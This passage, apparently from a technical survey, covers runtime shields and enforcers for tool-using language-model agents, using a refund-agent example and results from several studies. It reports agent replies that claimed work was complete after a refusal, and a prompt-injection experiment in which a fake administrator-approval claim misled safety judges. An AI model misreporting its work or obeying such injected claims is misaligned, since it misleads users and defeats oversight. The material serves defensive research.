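| At most two | 3 | Second |
| Three or more, or no limit | 4 or more | Never |

Every row has the same policy, budget and agent. Only the model of the mail service differs, and it determines whether the shield hardly interferes or prevents the agent from doing its job. The first row gives the same answer as counting calls. The third is probably worse than it looks, because a refund as the second call leaves no room for a lookup, so an agent that sensibly checks the order first could no longer issue the refund.

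Choosing a row is difficult because a good record doesn't prove that a second failure is impossible. In the game that Brorholt and colleagues build, the environment can choose any result with a probability above zero. If notices fail independently, even a tiny chance of failure therefore puts the mail service in the last row. A developer who controls the notify tool may be able to make a better row apply, for example by having the tool store each message and retry until it goes through. Otherwise the limit on failures is an assumption, like those that Xiao and colleagues write into their policies.

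### Shields before and after the agent's choice

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced these games to supervise learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward, so without supervision it discovers that an action is harmful by taking it. Bloem and others had proposed in 2015 that a shield could enforce safety rules on a system while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to learners, computing the shield before training from a safety policy and an abstraction (a simplified model of the environment).

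The main example is a 100-liter water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in each second while a valve is open, and up to 1 liter flows out whether it is open or not. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield computed from this game forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds at full inflow and no outflow would add 6 liters. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because closing it earlier could empty the tank before the valve may open again. In both cases the shield intervenes while the level is still within its limits, since a check on the current level alone would react too late.

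Alshiekh and colleagues describe placing a shield either before or after the agent's choice of action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, so the agent must be able to work from a restricted list. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. This also works with an agent that has finished training and receives no information about the shield. The agent can submit a ranking of several actions, from which the post-shield takes the first safe one, to keep replacements close to what the agent was trying to do.

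Replacing unsafe actions complicates training, because the learner still needs a reward for the action it proposed. The trainer can penalize the unsafe proposal or give it the reward the replacement earned. Neither method ensures that the trained agent stops proposing unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training.

If the software silently replaces an agent's tool call, such as a refund, with another, it could confuse the model about what it has done. The software can instead block the call and ask the model for a different one. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) takes this approach, with a shield derived from logged runs.

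### Correctness and minimum interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of their shields. The first, correctness, means that every trace produced under the shield satisfies the policy and that the agent always has at least one permitted action. Both parts hold if the run starts in the winning region, because every state there has a permitted action, and every environment response to that action leads to another state in the region.

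Minimum interference means that the shield forbids an action only when it must. To prove that their shield has this property, Alshiekh and colleagues consider an action it has forbidden. After that action, the environment can force a violation using only behavior that the abstraction allows. They then construct an environment in which every response allowed by the abstraction has a positive probability, so the forbidden action would carry some risk of a violation, whatever the agent did next. This environment is consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, so any correct shield has to forbid the action.

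The shield therefore interferes only as much as the model requires, which may be much more than the real environment requires. In the water tank, the shield sometimes forbids closing the valve even though the tank would not run dry if the outflow happened to stop. In the refund example, a shield that forbids every refund satisfies the definition if the model allows notices to fail without limit.

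Cano Córdoba notes that a safety game has only one maximally permissive winning strategy, which allows every play that any winning strategy allows. This strategy depends only on the current game state. Two developers who agree on the policy and the model will therefore compute the same list of permitted calls, so any dispute about an overly strict shield is a dispute about the policy or the model.

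### Experiments with learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four settings. The first used two grid worlds, in which a robot had to visit colored regions in a set order without hitting a wall. One grid contained bombs, where the robot could stay for at most two consecutive steps, and the other contained a moving opponent to avoid. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds, respectively. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the grid with the opponent, only the robot that ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty when the shield corrected it found the best path.

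In the second setting, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed. The third setting was the Atari game Seaquest, where the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen but no rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations of these rules without changing the learner's performance. In the last setting, the water tank, learners with and without a shield both found an optimal way to control the valve, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

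These results are good evidence that a shield need not make an agent worse at its task, but weaker evidence that this holds in environments nobody has modeled well. The grid-world shields used exact models, and the Seaquest shield took its inputs from the simulator's internal state, while the learner received only screen images.

Shields remained rare in practice. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to a lack of convenient software and the effort of writing a model. Their toolkit consists of Tempestpy, a Python library that computes a shield and attaches it to standard training software, and MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with automatically generated models.

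A shield can tolerate some risk by permitting actions whose risk is no higher than a set threshold. The risk of an action is the probability that the agent will eventually violate the policy if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. This is risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′), where the sum covers the possible next states s′, P is the probability of reaching each one, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a violation achievable from s′.

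In the refund example, suppose that each notice fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that refunds always go through. A refund that leaves k calls has a risk of 0.1 to the power k. A threshold of 0.01 permits refunds up to the third call, and a threshold of 0.001 permits them up to the second. A threshold of zero forbids all refunds, as the game does when notices can fail without limit.

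A positive threshold can also leave the agent without any acceptable action. If the refund was the third call and the first notice fails, the least risky action left is a second notice, but its risk of 0.1 exceeds the 0.01 threshold. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield then allows the second notice because no available action is less risky.

They used the same two thresholds in a grid world where a robot crosses slippery tiles near lava. The robot slips north or south on these tiles with probability 0.1, depending on how the tile tilts. They averaged five training runs for each setting. With either threshold, the robot earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

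In their other experiment, the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding an opponent. The threshold was zero. In the model, the opponent could make whatever moves were worst for the robot, although the actual opponent followed a fixed patrol route. The shielded robot quickly learned to reach the goal and continued to avoid the opponent. The unshielded robot's reward stayed low, and the number of times the opponent caught it kept rising. The worst-case model worked well because it left the robot a safe route to the goal, whereas a worst-case model of the mail service leaves the refund agent no safe way to reach its goal.

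### Keeping the game small

The refund game with at most one failed notice needs at most 48 states, which is the product of four automaton states, six possible numbers of calls left and two possible numbers of failures left. Each additional variable multiplies this number. Brorholt and colleagues point out that the computation needed to produce a shield therefore grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit lists every state, which limits it to small models.

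A shield is easier to compute if the abstraction omits everything irrelevant to the policy. The refund game, for instance, doesn't need to include what the customer ordered. Another option is to compute several small shields instead of one large one. Brorholt and colleagues did this for a line of self-driving cars that must neither collide nor drift too far apart. Their first attempt failed because no car can stop the one behind from running into it, so most of the cars had no winning strategy on their own. They then let each car's shield assume that the car behind keeps its distance, which that car's own shield guarantees. In their case studies, this reduced the computation from hours to seconds. An agent's shield could rely on a retrying mail tool in the same way, if somebody has checked that the tool does what the shield assumes.

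### When the model is wrong

A shield's model may omit something the environment can do. Suppose the refund shield assumes that at most one notice will fail, but the agent verifies, refunds and then sends two notices that both fail. The agent has one call left and could use it to send a third notice, which might succeed. But Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any behavior outside the model as a win for the agent, on the grounds that the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. After the second notice fails, the shield therefore permits every action, including another refund.

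This rule makes sense while the shield is being computed, because accounting for results that can't happen would make the shield stricter than necessary. During a run, however, the rule removes the protection just when something unexpected happens. A developer can add a check for results that contradict the model and switch to the weaker call-counting test when one occurs. In the example, that test would still block everything except notify.

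A model can also include failures that never happen, which makes the shield block harmless calls. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the fixed model as a key limitation of existing shields. When the real environment departs from this model, a shield may block useful behavior or keep the agent from ever completing its duties. The paper proposes stating the assumptions explicitly, monitoring for violations during the run, and revising the specification automatically when one occurs.

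Even with a correct model, the shield may receive its information late. A mail service might accept a message and report only later that it bounced. Cano Córdoba analyzes games in which the agent cannot yet observe the environment's most recent moves, so it must choose an action that is safe in every state the game might currently be in. Remembering its own latest actions narrows down these states. In one of his examples, the agent has two actions, and which one is safe depends on what it did last, so it has no winning strategy without that memory. A game with delay is equivalent to an ordinary game whose states also include the agent's recent actions. The size of this ordinary game can grow exponentially with the delay.

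### When the model has to be learned

Many environments have no available model. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, build one during training. Their program turns the learner's experience into an automaton and merges situations that appear to behave alike, so a bad outcome in one place also counts against similar actions elsewhere. It recomputes the shield regularly as data accumulates.

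At first, the automaton contains almost no transitions. The usual algorithm would forbid every untried action, since no known response to it stays in the winning region, so the learner could never try anything new. Waga and colleagues therefore treat untried actions as safe, so they can guarantee safety only in the limit, once the learner has tried every available action and its episodes are long enough to reach every state.

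Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven benchmarks, with 30 training runs for each. Training with the learned shield produced fewer episodes with unwanted behavior on all seven. In a car-racing task, the number fell by about 77% compared with unshielded training. In a grid world with a randomly moving second robot, it fell only from an average of 6,996 to 5,623. The final shielded controller in that grid world completed 73% of its test episodes safely, compared with 80% for the unshielded one. Waga and colleagues think this is probably because the merging made some useful actions look dangerous. Violations during training may be acceptable in a simulator, but a refund agent that learned this way on real customers would have to make mistakes with real money before it learned to avoid them.

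Sometimes a developer knows which results are possible but not how likely they are. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range for each probability and narrows it as data comes in. Suppose the estimated risk of an action lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits it. The robust shield is safer, but it may block so much that the learner never gathers the data needed to narrow the range.

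Using a single best estimate of each probability instead of a range avoids this choice but can break the guarantee. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) shows in experiments that shields built on such estimates can violate the required level of safety. The paper's own shield assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data. We can then be as confident that the agent meets the required level of safety as we are that the ranges contain the true probabilities.

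## Halting, refusing a call or repairing a run: what each can enforce

In the examples so far, the enforcer has mostly refused single calls. It could also halt the run or send a missing notice itself, and each power lets it enforce different policies. Security researchers worked out the main differences for ordinary programs in the early 2000s. Much of their theory assumes that stopping is harmless, but an agent that pays a refund and then stops before sending the required notice has broken the rules.

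### What halting alone can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. Firewalls and operating-system security kernels are examples. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because termination can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions.

For a monitor to enforce a policy by halting the program, whether an execution satisfies the policy must depend on that execution alone. A rule against leaking a secret fails this condition, because whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different. Once a partial execution violates the policy, every continuation must also violate it. The monitor can't see the future and the program may stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation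 on the assumption that a later step will repair it. Finally, every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never act on it.

The refund agent's rule ¬refund W verify meets all three conditions. The notice rule, G(refund → F notify), fails the second because the trace "verify, refund" violates it but its extension "verify, refund, notify" does not. Schneider uses a similar example, in which a seller must serve any customer who has paid. After the payment, a monitor can block every action except serving the customer, but it can't make the seller act.

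A call budget lets the enforcer halt the run before a refund that would leave no call for the notice. But halting cannot prevent a violation if the agent issues the refund while it still has a call left and then ends the run without sending the notice.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, because it can't stop the events that violate them. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds, since terminating the program doesn't stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues build this limit into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating the actions an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe. An enforcer for the refund agent can prevent calls, but it can only observe their results and the passing of time. If the shop required a notice within ten minutes of each refund, halting the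 agent would make a violation more likely.

Schneider also points out that a monitor can enforce a policy by enforcing a stricter one. For example, an enforcer that forbids all refunds enforces the notice rule, but it also blocks every legitimate refund.

### Suppressing and inserting calls

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the monitor as an editor of the program's stream of actions. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop an action and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions, and an edit automaton can do all of these.

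An enforcer should be sound and transparent. It is sound if every sequence it lets through satisfies the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of every execution that already complied. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an enforcer that blocks everything is sound for any policy that an empty run satisfies.

The following table gives a refund policy for each power, assuming that permitted calls succeed.

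| Power | Policy | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | No refund before verification | Halts the run when the agent proposes an unverified refund |
| Suppression | At most one refund, followed by a notice, for an agent whose software makes it end every run with a notice | Refuses the second refund and lets the run continue to its notice |
| Insertion | A standard notice after every refund | Sends the notice when the agent tries to end the run without one |
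| Editing | A notice in the agent's own words after every refund | Holds the refund until the agent proposes the notice, then executes both |

Halting cannot enforce the suppression policy, because halting at the second refund would leave the first without a notice. Refusing the second refund works only because something outside the enforcer guarantees that the notice will come. Ligatti and colleagues distinguish programs that may perform any sequence of actions from those that earlier analysis has limited to certain sequences. A language-model agent is normally unrestricted, so refusing one of its actions does not guarantee what it will do next.

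The last policy needs editing because the enforcer can't write the agent's message. Ligatti and colleagues note more generally that a monitor may lack data, such as a password, that an inserted action requires. The refund enforcer could not insert a verification either, since only the customer has the code.

Holding back a call also causes a problem, because the model is supposed to receive the result before it writes its next call. For interactive programs like this, Ligatti and colleagues recommend "precise enforcement", in which the monitor lets each action of a compliant run through before it checks the next one. If a developer can change the tools, they can avoid the delay with a single tool that pays the refund and sends a message supplied by the agent.

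### A halted run is a finished run

Once an enforcer halts an agent, no more calls can be added to the trace. For the refund agent, this is safe in the states "unverified" and "verified", where the run complies if it stops. In "notice owed", the run is in violation but one more call could repair it, so halting makes the violation permanent.

Halting can do damage even after a bad prefix. Suppose the agent has paid a customer without verifying them. The run can no longer satisfy the whole policy, but the agent can still send the notice that the second rule requires. If the enforcer halts the agent immediately, the notice is never sent and the second rule is broken too. The enforcer would do better to refuse further refunds and allow the notice, which requires it to track each rule separately.

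The theory assumes throughout that stopping is safe. Ligatti and colleagues, for instance, assume that a program that has taken no actions has not violated its policy. This holds for the refund agent's original policy, but it fails if the shop has already granted the refund and added the rule F refund, because halting the agent before its first call then leaves a customer without their money.

An enforcer therefore needs something other than halting for states with an open duty. It has four options.

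A shield refuses the call that would create the duty, so it acts before any harm occurs. But an agent whose job is to pay refunds must eventually take on the duty to send a notice. The shield can keep that notice possible by refusing badly timed refunds, but it cannot make the agent send it.

**Inserting the missing action.** If the agent tries to stop without sending the notice, the enforcer can fill in a standard one with the order number and amount from the trace and send it. Of the four options, only this one makes up for the model's omission without needing a person. The inserted call can still fail, so the developer should let the enforcer retry it without using the agent's call budget.

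**Undoing the effect.** Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes enforcement, which counters a violation before it happens, from runtime adaptation, in which the monitor may let a violation happen and then limit its effects. Undoing an action belongs to adaptation. It can work for a changed file that has a backup, but nothing can undo the refund in the example, because the customer can decline a request to send the money back. Even a perfect reversal would leave the refund in the trace, so the policy has to specify whether a reversed refund still needs a notice.

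When the software hands a run over to a person, the duty stays open until somebody acts on it. The software must pass on what the agent has done and what remains to be done, and the policy must count the person's notice as fulfilling the duty. If nobody is available, handing over has the same effect as halting.

### A theory of what agent guardrails can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the earlier theory to agents that call tools. Its enforcer intercepts each call before it executes and can allow it, block it or substitute another. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. It must not email personal data to an unapproved recipient, exceed a daily payment limit for any recipient, or send anything after the user revokes its access.

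Ray first assumes that the enforcer always has correct answers to factual questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. Under this assumption, an enforcer can be both sound and transparent for a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the enforcer has enough memory to recognize the policy's bad prefixes.

One half of the proof is straightforward, since an enforcer that recognizes bad prefixes can refuse any call that would produce one. For the other half, suppose a policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace violates it although none of the trace's prefixes is bad. Let an agent propose this trace one call at a time. At each step, the calls so far also begin some compliant trace, and the enforcer cannot tell which trace the agent is following. Transparency requires it to allow the call. It therefore allows every call, and the agent produces the violating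 trace. Ray shows that randomizing the enforcer's decisions does not help.

The example policy outside the class requires a confirmation to eventually follow every payment, which has the same form as the refund agent's notice rule. An edit automaton can enforce this policy by holding each payment until the confirmation comes, but Ray's enforcer cannot. Ray attributes the difference to irreversible effects. This explanation seems incomplete, because the enforcer acts before the payment executes and could hold an irreversible payment as easily as a reversible one. The definition of transparency rules out holding payments, since it requires each call in a compliant run to execute at its own step. That requirement is reasonable for an agent that waits for results, but a shop that can accept delayed refunds doesn't have to impose it.

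Ray's assumption that blocking is always a safe default is a more serious limitation for finite runs. Under the theory, only calls that have effects count, and a blocked call has none, so blocking can never create a bad prefix. This works for the email assistant's three rules, because doing nothing breaks none of them.

Refusing calls works less well for enforcing duties. Suppose the shop requires the agent to call notify immediately after a refund. This is a safety property, because any other call at that point produces a bad prefix. Ray's enforcer upholds the rule by blocking every call except notify. If the agent never proposes notify, the enforcer blocks every call until the run ends, and the run counts as safe under the theory even though the customer never receives a notice. The theorem is correct under its definitions, but on a finite run an enforcer must also ensure that the run complies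 when it ends.

Ray covers handing over to a person only as a special case of substitution, in which the person always supplies an action that complies with the policy. The theory does not cover people who choose wrongly.

A developer may also want to check whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can always answer this if the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up. For a restricted class of rules whose counters only rise, which includes spending limits, a program can answer it using a polynomial amount of memory.

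### Relying on a fallible judge

Software often has to rely on a model to detect personal data in an email, and the model is sometimes wrong. Such a model typically scores each call, and the enforcer blocks calls that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless calls. Ray uses a classical result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that for any given rate of missed violations there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. No combination of such models can do better without additional information, such as whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page that the agent read.

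A developer can set the threshold using a sample of known violations. If a run has H calls and the acceptable chance of missing any violation in it is δ, a miss rate of δ/H per call is enough, because the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances for each call. For the refund agent's five calls, a miss rate of 1% per call is enough to meet a limit of 5% per run. The guarantee holds on average, and only if violations in use resemble those in the sample. An enforcer that blocks every call also satisfies the guarantee.

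Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were attackers' goals. With a 5% limit on misses, the method blocked every instruction, whichever judge it used. The small sample is enough to explain this, because each calibration used half of the 35 violations, so 18 at most, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% limit however good the judge is. With a 10% limit, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. The result therefore reflects the difficulty of certifying a judge with little data more than how well judges can perform.

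An attacker can also mislead the judge. When Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the text that the judges read, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges compared. Calibrating a threshold on ordinary violations does not protect against this unless the developer has a reliable upper limit on how much an attacker can raise the miss rate.

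Refusing a call changes the rest of the run, since the agent may repeat the blocked call or try something else. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically until the enforcer blocks a call. One then stops safely, while the other may propose another violation. Recordings made without an enforcer therefore cannot show how much blocking a run will need.

Ray then ran an agent based on a small, 7-billion-parameter model 949 times under each of three conditions. A strict enforcer reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 but intervened on 78% of calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient enforcer intervened on 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction small enough to be due to chance. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict enforcer and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes those five as evidence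 that refusals alter later behavior, although variation between runs might account for some of them.

### What refusing leaves undone

Even an enforcer that judges every call correctly can't make the agent propose the right one. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured the consequences with an agent that carries out a project plan over 44 turns. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions a finished step again. The agent should execute each step once when the user asks for it, if the user has not canceled it and the agent has completed its prerequisites. It should repeat a step only when the user explicitly orders it to.

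One experiment compared four setups. With ten-step plans and the model Qwen3-235B without reasoning at each turn, 38% of runs were completely correct when the model received only the conversation. Adding an accurate checklist at each turn raised the share to 55%. Replacing the checklist with a direct instruction, such as to execute the step now or to treat it as already done, raised it to 84%. Combining this instruction with an enforcer that refused canceled, completed or premature steps raised it to 98%.

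The last increase is uncertain because the scoring counted a step as executed if the model quoted its completion code while declining to do the step. When Zhang and colleagues stopped counting these cases as executed, the difference between instructing and refusing was no longer statistically significant. The two also performed about equally well when the model reasoned at each turn.

The enforcer's remaining errors were mostly omissions. Zhang and colleagues examined 68 of them from ten sets of runs. In 17 cases the agent declined a step it had been instructed to take, and in 16 it used a wrong code. In the other 35, the enforcer had extracted the prerequisites incorrectly from the plan and refused a step the agent should have taken. So an enforcer that refuses calls leaves some omissions in place and causes others when its information is wrong.

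Users can also miss a refusal. With a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's reply read as though the work was complete in 70 of 86 refusals. When the enforcer reported the refusal within the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases. An enforcer that blocks a notice should therefore also ensure that the agent doesn't tell the customer it was sent.

How much the enforcer helps depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes. On an airline customer-service benchmark, it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted forbidden changes. On another benchmark, the agent had to recognize from free text when a planned action was due. When the enforcer applied a model's judgment of whether the action was due, Qwen3.6-35B's score fell from 63% to 55%. In a typical run, the enforcer refused about 22 of the agent's choices, and 17 of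 those choices were correct.

Refusing calls can also prevent a repair. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a simulated power grid with lines already overloaded. The agent needed several actions to bring the grid back within its limits. They first tried an enforcer that permits an action only if no line is overloaded afterwards. It refused every intermediate step, and the agent recovered in none of 21 runs. The refund agent could get stuck the same way if it had to both send a notice and do a fresh lookup. Neither call alone restores compliance, so an enforcer that requires compliance after every call would refuse both.

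One relaxation is to permit any action that doesn't noticeably increase the total overload, but the total can fall even when one line gets much worse. If two lines have overloads of 10 each and an action changes them to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1 while one line's overload almost doubles. With the best version of this rule, the agent recovered in 9 of the 21 runs. Zhou and colleagues instead check each line, and forbid any action that overloads a new line or raises an existing overload by more than about 5%. With their rule the agent recovered in all 21 runs. It also recovered in all 120 runs on a larger set of scenarios, compared with 96 under the best rule based on totals.

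Without any enforcer, the agent recovered in only one of the 21 runs. Refusals helped here because the agent could make up to three proposals at each step, so it could look for a better action after a refusal. The enforcer also had the unusual advantage of testing each proposal on a copy of the simulator first. The copy predicted the result exactly, so the enforcer never had to undo anything. No copy of a mail service can show whether a real message will arrive. The line-by-line comparison is easier to use in other systems. When several duties are open, an enforcer can permit a call that fulfills one of them without creating another, even though the run does not yet comply.

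### Refusing to let the agent stop

An agent can break a duty by ending its run, so an enforcer may also need to refuse to let it stop. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tests this for agents that answer questions from data, using a method called evidence-carrying termination. To finish, the agent must submit a certificate that links each part of its answer to recorded tool results. A fixed program checks that those results exist, come from successful calls and concern the right items and dates. It also recalculates any derived values. If a check fails, the program refuses the ending and gives the reason.

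In the main experiment, Liu compared the method with an existing controller that uses a critic to decide when the agent may stop. Of 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, the controller let 40 end with an unsupported answer, and the certificate check let none. Including another 66 runs that began with sufficient evidence, the agent reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 runs with the certificate check and 92 with the controller. The stricter check did not reduce the number of useful answers, but it used an average of 0.9 more turns and about 4,650 more tokens per run.

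These results come from 22 artificial tasks, and Liu designed most of the faults to match what the certificate checks. The enforcer could also only stop the agent from claiming to be finished, not make it produce a supported answer. In 35 of the 132 runs with certificates, the agent still had no supported answer when it ran out of turns and calls.

While the refund agent owes a notice, the enforcer can stop it from ending the run and refuse every call except notify. The model could still write text without making a call until its time runs out, so a shop that needs the notice sent in every case should have the enforcer insert the notify call as a last step.

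### Whether a failed check should allow or deny the call

Sometimes the check fails because a solver runs out of time or the service that hosts the judge is down. An enforcer fails open if it then allows the call and fails closed if it refuses. Liu's program fails closed. After any internal error, it refuses to let the agent stop, and the run continues. This is sensible because a wrong refusal only causes some extra work, as long as the agent has calls left.

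A single default for all calls works badly when the policy requires the agent to take certain actions. If the check fails when the agent tries to send a required notice, refusing the call may cause the violation. The default for each call should depend on whether wrongly allowing it or wrongly refusing it would be worse.

| Proposed move | If the enforcer wrongly allows it | If the enforcer wrongly refuses it | Better default |
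|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | The shop may lose money that it can't recover | The customer waits | Refuse |
| Notify, with a notice owed | The customer may receive a duplicate message | The customer may never receive the notice | Allow |
| Lookup or verify | The agent uses up a call | The agent may be unable to continue | Allow, unless the agent needs the call for a notice |
| End the run, with a notice owed | The duty remains open permanently | The agent continues for longer | Refuse |

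To apply these defaults, the enforcer needs a record of which duties are open and how many calls remain. The developer should keep this record separate from the more complex check, so that the two do not fail together.

When an enforcer's copy of the plan appears to be wrong, Zhang and colleagues suggest that it stop refusing actions and instead give instructions that the agent is free to ignore. A separate validator flagged every run in which incorrect prerequisites had led to a wrongful refusal, so switching to instructions in those runs would avoid refusing correct work. This fallback suits a project plan in which an extra step does little harm, but it does not suit a refund.

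An enforcer that allows a call whenever progression times out could let through the calls that make a violation unavoidable, because progression may be slowest when no compliant continuation is left.

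## Checking sequence policies on the tool calls of language-model agents

The methods described so far need a policy in temporal logic and a trace of clearly defined events. A company that deploys an agent usually has neither, because its rules are in a manual written for employees and its tools often return ordinary text. Software has to translate both before a monitor can run. When the software refuses a call, it also has to tell the language model, which may not act on the refusal.

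MENTOR, which Anand and colleagues released in October 2026, covers every step from the manual to the refusal of a tool call. Five other systems for agents differ from it in when they check a call, how they treat duties and how much they leave to language models.

### One booking through MENTOR

The running example is a travel manual with three rules. The agent must check the distance before booking anything. It may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km. It may book business class only if the traveler has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The agent checks the distance, which is 700 km, and then tries to book a business-class flight.

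To check this call, MENTOR uses a formal specification that it translated from the manual before the user arrived. Three language-model agents produce the specification. The translator writes it, and the evaluator writes test traces and labels each one compliant or non-compliant according to the manual. An ordinary program compares the specification's verdicts with these labels and sends disagreements to the translator, which can revise the specification or contest the label. The orchestrator settles any disputes that the translator and evaluator cannot resolve. The loop ends when the specification matches all the labels or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for this step, which a company has to perform once per manual.

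The specification combines temporal formulas, which cover the order of calls and the duties, with separate constraints on argument values. The ban on short flights, for example, becomes the formula G(short → G ¬flight), where "short" holds when a distance check returns less than 500 km. After one such result, the agent may never book a flight on that route. The business-class rule depends on an argument's value, so it becomes a constraint. If the class is "business", the trace must show an urgent reason and that no economy seat was available. MENTOR passes such constraints to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether any numbers, strings or truth values satisfy a set of conditions and, if so, finds some that do.

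During the run, another language model, the labeler, converts text into facts that the specification can use. It rewrites the user's request as a pseudo tool call, with fields for the origin, the destination, the class and whether the trip is urgent. Under the specification, this call requires the agent to make a booking. When the distance tool replies in free text, the labeler assigns the reply one label from a short list in the specification, or none. Here the label is "500 km or more", so the ban on short flights does not apply.

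MENTOR follows the run through a game graph of the kind used to compute shields. Each point in the graph represents the formulas that the rest of the run must satisfy, as in formula progression. At each of the agent's turns, MENTOR has marked some tools as unsafe and others as progressing, meaning they bring an open duty closer to completion. After the distance check, for example, booking a flight is marked as progressing, and ending the run is marked as unsafe because the agent still has to make the booking.

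The flight booking therefore satisfies the graph but violates the argument constraint, because the user gave no urgent reason. MENTOR blocks the call, then queries the solver for permitted values on the same route and finds that economy class would comply.

MENTOR can deliver this verdict in two ways. The prompt shield returns a message instead of the tool's result, quoting the rule from the manual and suggesting the same booking in economy class. If the agent makes a permitted call while a duty is still unfulfilled, MENTOR executes the call and adds a reminder to the result.

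The token shield acts earlier, while the model is writing the call. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Where p is a token's original probability, MENTOR replaces it with:

- 0 if the token can lead only to an unsafe tool name or would complete a forbidden value
- p + ηb if the token continues a progressing call
- p otherwise

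It then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Anand and colleagues set η to 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and rises with every step in which the agent does not make the progressing call, so the pressure on the agent grows. In the example, the token for "business" gets probability 0 and the one for "economy" gets a boost. MENTOR restricts each argument separately, so the model could still combine permitted values in a forbidden way. For this reason, MENTOR also checks the finished call. The token shield also needs access to the model's probabilities, which commercial providers generally do not expose in full.

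### What MENTOR counts as unsafe

Anand and colleagues define a safe call as one after which a compliant trace still exists, but they compute safety from a game, which is usually used to test whether the agent can guarantee compliance. They give no formal definition that shows which meaning they intend.

The paper's own example fits only the more permissive test, unless the game includes an unstated assumption about the environment. The duty requires a successful booking, which the agent cannot guarantee if every attempt may fail, yet MENTOR marks the booking as progress. In practice, "unsafe" seems to mean that no compliant trace is left, or that none would be left even if the tools eventually worked. With an unreliable mail service, MENTOR would let the refund agent pay a verified customer, whereas a shield that assumed the service might fail every time would forbid it.

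MENTOR also misses some bad prefixes. Its graph records which formulas remain but not how many calls are left, so MENTOR, as described, would allow the refund agent to issue a refund as its fifth and last call. The graph also covers tools but not their arguments. If economy class is full, no train runs and the traveler has no urgent reason, the argument constraint rules out every booking, but the graph would still show a flight booking as progress towards the duty.

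MENTOR normally blocks the agent from ending a run while a duty set by the manual is unfulfilled. In most of the experiments, however, it lifted this block after 25 calls, although the agent could make up to 40. After that point, the agent could end the run without having done what the manual required.

### Results over five runs

Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. By this measure, an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run, independent of the others, would pass only 59% of tasks. The table gives some of the results.

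| Agent | Domain | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Bank | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Healthcare | 0% | 85% | 59% |
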